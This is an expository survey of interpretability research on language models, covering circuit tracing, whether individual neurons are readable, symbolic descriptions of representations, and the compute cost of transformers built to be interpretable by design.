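Researchers often begin by replacing each feed-forward block with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to compute the block's output from its input using sparse features. Attention needs different replacements because it moves information between tokens. In a walk-through for GPT-2, *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) uses two more types, one for determining which tokens to attend to and one for the information that attention passes on.

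Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, then extract and test a circuit as follows:

1. Estimate how much each unit increases the lead of correct answers over wrong ones.
2. Take the highest-ranked units as the candidate circuit.
3. Keep the circuit active and set every other unit to its average activation. The share of the lead that remains measures sufficiency.
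4. Set the circuit's units to their averages and leave the others alone. The drop in the lead measures necessity.

If the correct answers lead by 4.0 in the full model and by 3.6 with only the circuit active, the circuit is 90% sufficient. It may still be unnecessary, because another group of units could produce the same result when the circuit is disabled.

The 90% would describe the replacement network, not the original. If the replacement lost part of the original's method, the circuit can't include that part, however well it scores. Yan and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing circuits only from replacements with nearly equal loss (the average negative log-likelihood per token). Their own replacement splits each weight matrix into two matrices that are mostly zeros, so each unit connects to few inputs and outputs. Splitting one matrix in GPT-2 Small took a few thousand tokens of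 text, while the trained alternatives needed about a million.

Errors accumulate when the whole network is replaced. With all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 Small in the new form, the loss was 3.90. Retraining the nonzero weights lowered it to 3.44. Before retraining, the replacement gave the actual next token about 37% less probability, as a geometric average, than it did afterward. But Yan and colleagues retrained it to predict text rather than to match GPT-2, so the lower loss is weak evidence that it works the way GPT-2 does.

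The units can also be too coarse. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 uses certain attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block, to copy the name "Mary". *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) found that a single head of this kind contains several overlapping subfunctions. A circuit diagram that shows the head as one box leaves out these subfunctions.

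Tracing a circuit can also take a lot of work. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers worked intensively for months to find the group of neurons involved in one task. Those neurons did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. AI agents can now run many of the experiments, so the same work would probably take less time today. But finding a circuit faster doesn't by itself make it work on a new format.

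### Were the neurons readable all along?

Researchers would have less need for sparse autoencoders and transcoders if they could interpret the original neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reports that a model's computation can be described as sparsely using neurons as using autoencoder features, and it traces circuits directly through the neurons. This avoids training a replacement and the reconstruction error that comes with it.

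Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, made a broader claim that October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He helped discover the early evidence for superposition and now thinks the field misread it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he argues that the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape common to both. In language models, he found neurons that gradually acquired related uses. One began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

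Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job and 7% have two related jobs, while he doesn't yet understand 2–4%. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI, which used weaker tools on an older model, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what is treated as a single job.

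In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

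The "John" neuron also helps explain why estimates differ so much. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, points out that researchers use several criteria to decide whether a neuron has a single meaning, and that a neuron can pass one and fail another. The "John" neuron fails the criterion that its inputs be coherent but passes the criterion that it have a single role in the computation.

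The type of network may also matter. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. Cammarata thinks later changes in architecture made networks easier to interpret, which could reconcile the two findings.

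### Naming the parts is not following the calculation

Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire tested the claim more formally on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few specialised blocks called experts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts to zero for every token, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of what each tested neuron does. Using these descriptions, another model distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

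High accuracy in a neuron's description is less impressive when the neuron rarely activates strongly. Suppose a neuron activates strongly in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the description gives the right answer for 95% of those passages and 95% of the rest. It would correctly identify 95 of the 100 but also flag 495 others, so only 16% of the flagged passages would strongly activate the neuron.

In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the damage that a replacement could have undone. The remaining error may be small for one neuron, but Yan's results for GPT-2 suggest that such errors could add up if descriptions replaced every neuron at once.

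A small average increase in loss can also hide large errors on unusual inputs. If the original loss was 2.0 per token, an increase of 2.9% is 0.058. If one token in a hundred accounted for all of that increase, the model's probability for the correct token would fall by a factor of about 330 in those cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott similarly argue that edge cases account for much of a model's complexity and are often where risks arise.

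A few weeks later, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token if the loss may rise by the same 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons per token, but a smaller share of their total. The table shows the four families of dense models, which don't divide their feed-forward blocks into experts.

| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
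|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Someone who spent one second on each description would need 79 hours to read about the neurons behind a single token in the largest Gemma model, and would still not know how those neurons interact. Answering a narrower question, such as why the model predicted "Mary" over "John", probably involves far fewer neurons.

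Very different estimates of how much people understand can therefore both be reasonable. Cammarata's 90% is the share of neurons with an identifiable main function. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, quoted in *Media Monitor*, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings. Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch.

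### Equations for a network's representations

Another approach is to replace the network's internal lists of numbers with a formula. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, start from the problem of word order. If a network represented a sentence by adding up one list per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would look the same. Their formula pairs each word with its role:

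$$E=W\Bigl(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Bigr)+b$$

Here *f* is a list of numbers representing a word, *r* is a list representing its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. *W* stretches the result and *b* shifts it.

In a small example that leaves out the verb, *W* and *b*, cats are 2, dogs are 5, birds are 3, the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). "Cats chase dogs" becomes 2 × (1, 1) + 5 × (1, −1) = (7, −3), and "dogs chase cats" becomes (7, 3). Neither number in (7, −3) stands for cats or dogs alone, but together they encode which animal has which role. Subtracting 5 × (1, −1) and adding 3 × (1, −1) changes the object from dogs to birds. The result is (5, −1), which is what the formula gives for "cats chase birds".

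McCoy and colleagues fitted such formulas to GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. When they replaced the model's own representations of the input with the formulas' results in every layer, its accuracy fell by at most 2.36% on any task. They also tested whether editing the representations would change the model's answer as expected. For example, when the model was given −2 + 3 × −4, they changed the internal 3 to an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time, and the average success rate over 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

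This is a good reply to the strong version of Rudin's argument. The formula began as an imitation, but the edits show that the network's behaviour depends on the structure it describes. The formula still falls well short of replacing the network, because it describes the representations but not how the network produces them or uses them to reach an answer. A person also has to propose the roles, which is easy for "subject" and "object" but much harder for an open-ended conversation. Fitting each task and layer separately produces 150 sets of constants, and nobody can interpret the constants individually. The analysis of this one model took just over 3,000 GPU hours, or about four months on one GPU, although that included comparing five kinds of role and repeating each fit five times.

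### What can this understanding replace?

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone can condense a model with terabytes of weights into a paragraph, since a paragraph that captured its behaviour would suggest that the model could have been far smaller. This argument is close to Rudin's and is convincing about complete explanations, but it applies less to partial ones. For example, a researcher who wants to know how GPT-OSS keeps track of the subject of a sentence doesn't need to know how it writes poetry.

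Partial understanding can already replace additional training for some purposes. In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose individual neurons by what activates them and what they contribute. Adding these neurons' contributions steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

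Partial understanding can't yet replace testing under new conditions. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that a main reason for studying these models is to anticipate their behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that fits a neuron's activations on ordinary text may not hold in those situations, just as Chinchilla's circuit worked less well after a small change in format.

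Analyzing a trained transformer also can't replace a readable model when someone needs to know that a factor played no part in a decision. Anyone can see that the three-rule list for predicting rearrest doesn't use race. In a transformer, finding a circuit that uses race shows that race matters, but failing to find one shows little unless the search covered nearly everything the network does. One leading group has also made complete coverage less of a priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) wrote that Anthropic's team had shifted away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable parts, and toward work with nearer-term uses and descriptions at other levels of detail.

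## What does it cost to build a language model that is interpretable by design?

Nobody can yet fully explain how a large transformer works after training, so some researchers try to build language models that are interpretable from the start. Language is the hardest case for interpretable design. No short theory predicts the next word of a text, whereas seismologists could start from the Omori–Utsu law and hydrologists from conservation of water. Data are also plentiful, so restricting the model removes less estimation error. And language models keep improving as developers add parameters, text and computing power, so a restriction that makes training less efficient produces a worse model from the same resources.

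The designs that follow are therefore transformers, or close relatives, with restricted wiring, rather than short formulas. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls a design intrinsically interpretable if its readable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing one directly changes the output. This causal test is useful but not sufficient, because every neuron in an ordinary transformer also passes it. It also matters whether a person can say what a part does, and how much of the model is covered by the parts they can explain.

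### Transformers with almost no connections

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, each neuron reads from every number in a token's representation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI removed nearly all of these connections. They trained models on Python code and, after every training step, kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix held 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.6 and half the weights were kept, 0.9 and −0.6 would remain. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. Training starts with all the weights and gradually keeps fewer, until about one in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models.

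The team then looked for circuits on 20 small tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They gave every node (a neuron or a similarly small unit) an on–off switch and trained the switches to minimise

$$\text{task loss}+c\times(\text{number of nodes left on}).$$

A task's circuit is the smallest set of nodes that reaches a task loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right answer, when all other nodes are held at their average activation. Circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code.

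The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the copied signal determines the answer.

More impressively, the researchers predicted a failure by reading the model's circuit for closing nested lists. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, so two brackets give 0.2 in 10 tokens but only 0.02 in 100. The researchers predicted that the model would therefore get the depth wrong on long lists, and tests confirmed this even with the whole network running. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

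People can understand only parts of these models. The team chose three circuits because they looked simple and worked through them by hand, which took about a day each. More complex tasks still involved nodes that served several functions.

The team estimates that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second in the units built for solid blocks and about 60 trillion elsewhere. The team expects some improvement but thinks such models are unlikely ever to match frontier models. Making the network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it both more accurate and easier to interpret, but the team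 had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

One possible way around the trade-off is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. The team trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other before every attention and feed-forward block. They then changed a signal in the sparse model from its value for a double quotation mark to its value for a single one, and passed the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. Both tests used models with only four layers.

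### Do the small circuits describe the model?

A circuit can give the right answers without being what the full model uses. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work on simple stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. It then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". The method can therefore assemble a circuit for a task the model never learned.

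Another test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the answer is "him". Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by using either the first name's gender or the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full model chose correctly 81% of the time, so it must have used the first name. Many of the pruned circuits used the second name and failed almost every time on these prompts.

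As Drori says, these results count against the pruning method, not sparse training. Drori also set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average value, which made circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful. The OpenAI team had checked that disabling a circuit ruined performance on its task, and the team's prediction about long lists held for the full model. But a small circuit with a good score needs such checks before anyone relies on it.

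In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether people can understand single weights, without choosing tasks to test them on. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. For one weight in the OpenAI model, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from". Removing that weight raised the average loss by 0.00042. Restoring it only at those two words undid the whole increase, while restoring it everywhere else undid none of it. A rule passed if restoring the weight where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the effect, restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half the text.

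On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model reliably passed the test, compared with 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture as Drori's, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small public model. The test is causal and covers a random sample of weights instead of hand-picked circuits. But most of the nonzero weights failed, and the rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. Some failures may come from the rules themselves, which could refer to nearby words but not easily to meaning or to events many words earlier.

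### Separate streams and heads

In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) kept most of the weights but separated the parts of the network. Attention writes to one list of numbers, the token stream, and the feed-forward blocks write to another, the context stream, instead of both adding to the same list. The design also limits how attention heads exchange information.

The model has six heads with 86 numbers each. An ordinary layer can mix all 516 numbers with a matrix of 266,256 weights. In the limited version, which Kerce and Fox call Kronecker mixing, a table of 36 weights shows how much each head passes to each other head. In the strictest version, the heads exchange nothing at this step.

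| Design | Validation loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixing | 2.42 | – |
| Limited mixing between attention heads | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Separate attention heads | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Separate attention heads and feed-forward channels | 2.62 | 8% |

These models trained on school materials and had 29 million parameters according to the abstract, or about 23 million according to the description of the experiment. The baseline in the table already has two streams, so the table leaves out the effect of splitting the stream. In a separate test with a larger vocabulary and less training, splitting it raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, or 3.5%. If the two increases simply compound, limited mixing raises the loss by about 6% compared with a standard transformer, and full separation by about 12%.

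"Interpretable" here means that a researcher can isolate the model's parts. Removing the token stream from a trained model raised the loss by 36%, and removing the context stream raised it by 9.5%. These tests are causal, but they show only that both streams matter. A companion paper by the same two researchers, *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (2026), provides more useful evidence. Switching off heads that attend to recent words did little damage to a related design's handling of meaning (an effect size of 0.16) and much more to an ordinary transformer's (0.67).

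The design does not label what each part does. In the version with separate attention heads, one head identified the correct antecedent of a pronoun 48.3% of the time, compared with 25–30% for the dense model's heads, but someone had to think of testing for pronouns to discover this. A person can read the whole 36-number table, but not the feed-forward blocks or the calculation that determines where each head attends.

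### Prototypes in place of attention

The Prototype Transformer has fewer and more recognisable paths between words. Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, replaced attention with 32 channels per layer, each controlled by a learned list of numbers called a prototype. At token *i*, channel *k* holds a weighted average of information *v* from earlier tokens:

$$m_k=\frac{\sum_{j<i}\beta_k^{\,i-j}\,g_{jk}\,v_j}{\sum_{j<i}\beta_k^{\,i-j}\,g_{jk}}$$

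The weight *g* is larger when token *j* resembles the prototype, and β sets how fast the token's contribution to the channel decays. That contribution halves every 6.6 tokens when β = 0.9 and every 69 tokens when β = 0.99. At the current token, the model reads most from the channels whose prototypes that token resembles.

The largest Prototype Transformer has 12 layers and a width of 512. Its perplexity was 29.5, compared with 25.8 for a transformer of the same depth and width in the style of Meta's Llama, a difference of 0.13 in loss, or about 4%. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, it scored 67.6 against 71.6. But when a language model judged freely written text, it preferred the Prototype Transformer's, with a rating lead that implies winning about 57% of the time. In smaller models, the perplexity gap grew with context length, from 15% at 256 tokens to 34% at 2,048. The main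 limit seems to be how much each channel can carry, more than the number of channels. At 2,048 tokens, doubling the model's width cut its perplexity from 83.0 to 70.2, while doubling the number of channels cut it only to 76.1.

Here "interpretable" means that the channels correspond to nameable concepts, and the evidence that they do is mixed. GPT-5.1 looked at the texts that most activated each prototype and rated how clearly one theme stood out. Prototypes averaged 6.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the Llama-style model and 3.2 for a null model. The average prototype still had almost four unrelated themes. The causal tests gave better results. Disabling a prototype that seemed to represent "female" lowered the probability of "women" by as much as 16.6% in one sentence, though by only 3.1% on average, and hardly changed the model's overall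 perplexity. Yordanov and colleagues warn against trusting the labels too much. A person could read a list of all 384 prototypes, but each layer also has an ordinary feed-forward block that the prototypes don't explain.

### A bottleneck at every layer

Sparse autoencoders extract features from a trained model's activations, but the model may not use those features. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar step into the model itself. Before each feed-forward block, a bottleneck converts the representation into a small number of active features and rebuilds it from those alone. The block receives only this reconstruction, so its output depends only on the active features.

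At a width of 2,048, the design allows for up to 4.2 million features. Storing a direction for each would normally take 8.6 billion numbers per layer, far too many to be practical, so the design computes the directions instead. Each feature has a binary number, and each coordinate of its direction is based on a fixed selection of that number's digits, which differs between coordinates. The design counts the ones in the selection, and an even count gives a plus and an odd count a minus. Feature 5 is 101, so a coordinate based on the first and last digits gets a plus, and one based only on the last gets a minus. For feature 4, which is 100, both signs flip. With a suitable choice of selections, any two directions are nearly perpendicular, so the features interfere little with each other.

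The team trained models with about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters and measured the cost by training dense models until their loss was within 1%.

| Model | Tokens, dense | Tokens, parity | Time per token | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million parameters | 2.13 billion | 20 billion | 1.47 times | about 14 times |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 3.0 billion | 20 billion | 1.22 times | about 8 times |

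The larger parity model ended slightly ahead of its dense partner and the smaller one slightly behind, so matching each pair more closely would widen the difference between the rows. This is encouraging for larger models, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Reversing a model's answer on three standard circuit tests took fewer edits to the bottleneck's features than to sparse autoencoder features. This is good causal evidence that the bottleneck's features are part of the model's computation. But they weren't easier to describe, scoring 0.80 on an automated test of written descriptions, compared with 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of sparse autoencoder. The bottleneck also leaves attention unrestricted, because applying it to attention made the results harder to interpret.

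### Named concepts at eight billion parameters

The builders of a concept-bottleneck model name its parts in advance, whereas all the designs described so far leave people to name the parts afterwards. The largest concept-bottleneck language model is Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs. Most of what follows comes from the company's own paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026).

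Guide Labs first needed labelled text. Its software extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a model that labelled over a trillion tokens. Steerling itself is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked words and can write several at once. Its concept layer sits between the transformer and the final step that scores each possible word. The score for a word *y* is a sum:

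$$\text{score}_y=\sum_k c_k\,(e_k\cdot w_y)+\text{the unnamed part}$$

Here *c* is how active a concept is, *e* is the concept's direction and *w* is the word's direction. Suppose "insulin" scores 3.2, of which 2.0 comes from "diabetes", 0.5 from "medication" and 0.7 from the unnamed part. Setting "diabetes" to zero lowers the score to 1.2. A user can read and edit this sum exactly, but it covers only the last step. It is as hard as before to follow how a transformer with billions of parameters computed that "diabetes" was active, and the unnamed part could contain any information.

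The company reports that Steerling comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so if those models averaged 60 points, Steerling would score at least about 54. This comparison can't isolate the concept layer's effect on accuracy, because Steerling also had less training. The company's smaller models provide a better comparison, since they were trained with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. Madsen and colleagues report a small offset that stayed constant with scale. They also say that larger models predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual.

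The concept layer holds 4% of Steerling's parameters. In the tiny models that Barbiero and colleagues trained on children's stories, a version of the same design had 6.07 million parameters, compared with 4.21 million for the plain model, so part of the relative overhead shrinks as models get larger.

There is little outside evidence, and it is less favourable. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Steerling's concept controls alongside methods for an ordinary language model, and concluded that such methods could not correct the models' errors even when internal representations were nearly perfect.

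### What a higher loss costs in computing power

A loss 2.5% higher sounds negligible, but it can take a lot of extra training to remove. A common way to estimate how much is the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. For a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens,

$$L=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

The first term is a floor that no model of this kind can get below, the second falls as the model grows, and the third falls with more data. Training takes about 6*ND* operations. With the best balance between size and data, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to computing power to the power −0.154, so doubling the computing power removes only about 10% of it. If a restriction raises the loss from *L* to *L*′, the share of its computing power that the model is in effect using falls by a factor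 of

$$\left(\frac{L'-1.69}{L-1.69}\right)^{6.5}.$$

| Loss of the ordinary model | Cost of a 2.5% penalty | Cost of an 8% penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.4 times | 3 times |
| 2.5 | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| 2.0 | 2.6 times | 15 times |

The same percentage increase in loss matters more for better models, because they have less avoidable loss left. A penalty measured at 29 million parameters could therefore matter much more in frontier models if the percentage stayed the same, but it may not. If a restriction always multiplies the required computing power by the same factor, the gap in loss shrinks as models improve, but if it raises the lowest loss a model can reach, no amount of training will close the gap.

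The fixed offset that Guide Labs claims would be the most favourable of these outcomes, but the paper describes a shift in the scaling exponents. If the exponent for loss fell from 0.154 to 0.150, matching a standard model would take another 20% more computing power for every thousandfold increase in that model's computing power. Guide Labs also used its smaller models to predict Steerling's loss to within 0.11. That is a good forecast, but the error is nearly twice the 0.06 penalty from limited mixing in the Dual-Stream Transformer, so it can't rule out a penalty of that size.

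Applied to the other designs, the law gives these rough figures:

| Design | Basis | Extra training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-Stream, limited mixing | Loss 2.5% higher, or about 6% with the split stream | 1.7 times, or 3.6 |
| Dual-Stream, fully separate | Loss 8% higher, or about 12% with the split stream | 5 times, or 10 |
| Prototype Transformer | Loss 4% higher | 1.7 times |
| Parity bottleneck, 1.3 billion parameters | Measured | 8 times |
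| Weight-sparse transformer | Developers' estimate | 100 to 1,000 times |

The first three rows are the least certain. The floor depends on the text and how it is divided into tokens, and it could be much lower for school materials split with a small vocabulary. With a floor of 1.0, the Dual-Stream figures of 1.7 and 5 would fall to 1.3 and 2.4. The law also assumes the best balance of size and data, which these small experiments weren't designed to achieve.

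The parity experiment allows a partial check of the law. For the larger dense model, the predicted loss is 2.93 and the actual loss was 2.83. For the smaller one, the figures are 3.30 and 3.14, so the constants are slightly off but usable. They also suggest that eight times is too low, because a model with 1.3 billion parameters is too large for 3 billion tokens. By the law, a dense model of about 260 million parameters could reach the same loss with about 40% less computing power. The parity model needs about 14 times as much computing power as that 260-million-parameter model.

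### Would anyone pay for it?

Suppose two developers have equal budgets, and one builds an interpretable model that needs eight times as much computing power to reach the same loss. By the scaling law, its avoidable loss will be about 38% higher than the other model's. Most customers will choose the better model, and their money will pay for that developer's next one. This competition argument holds even if customers value interpretability, as long as they care more about getting the right answer.

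Developers can wait instead of paying more. If better hardware, larger budgets and better methods together gave them ten times as much effective computing power each year, a model that took 1.7 times as much computing power to build would be delayed by about three months. A factor of eight would mean 11 months, and a factor of 100 to 1,000 would mean two to three years. A developer who sells to hospitals or banks might accept a three-month delay. Waiting wouldn't remove the extra running costs, though, and a weight-sparse model would also cost 100 to 1,000 times as much for every answer. The Prototype Transformer has an advantage in running costs because its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. It generated text faster than the Llama-style model from about 32,000 tokens on.

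A buyer with a legal duty to explain decisions might pay a lot for a readable model. But none of these designs would let a lender prove, as a short rule list can, that a factor such as race played no part in a decision. In Steerling, the factor could affect the decision through the unnamed part or through the transformer that activates the concepts. In the others, it could do so through components that nobody has interpreted.

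If a law required all developers to build readable models, the companies it covered would no longer be at a disadvantage to each other for doing so. The law would have to define "readable", and Gao, Meng and colleagues report that the field has no accepted measure. Developers not covered by the law could also keep building ordinary models.

The OpenAI team proposes a use for sparse models that doesn't require them to compete with ordinary models. They would build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 (2020), learn which circuits recur, and then look for those circuits in frontier models. GPT-3's original training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so a sparse equivalent might need 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶, though newer methods reach GPT-3's level with less compute. They also suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception. In a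 follow-up post, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers calls having to train a special model a downside, but one worth accepting because the circuits are so clean.

The benefit of an interpretable design also depends on how readable ordinary models are. Arora and colleagues found that ordinary models' neurons can describe a computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. If so, a special design has to offer more than sparse descriptions. Prototypes were modestly more readable than ordinary models, and results for parity features were mixed. Weight-sparse models gave the clearest circuits but cost the most by far. Steerling may be cheap enough for a company to sell, but it explains only the final step of each prediction. Its cost is also the easiest to determine, because an independent team could train two models on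 the same data, one with the concept layer and one without.
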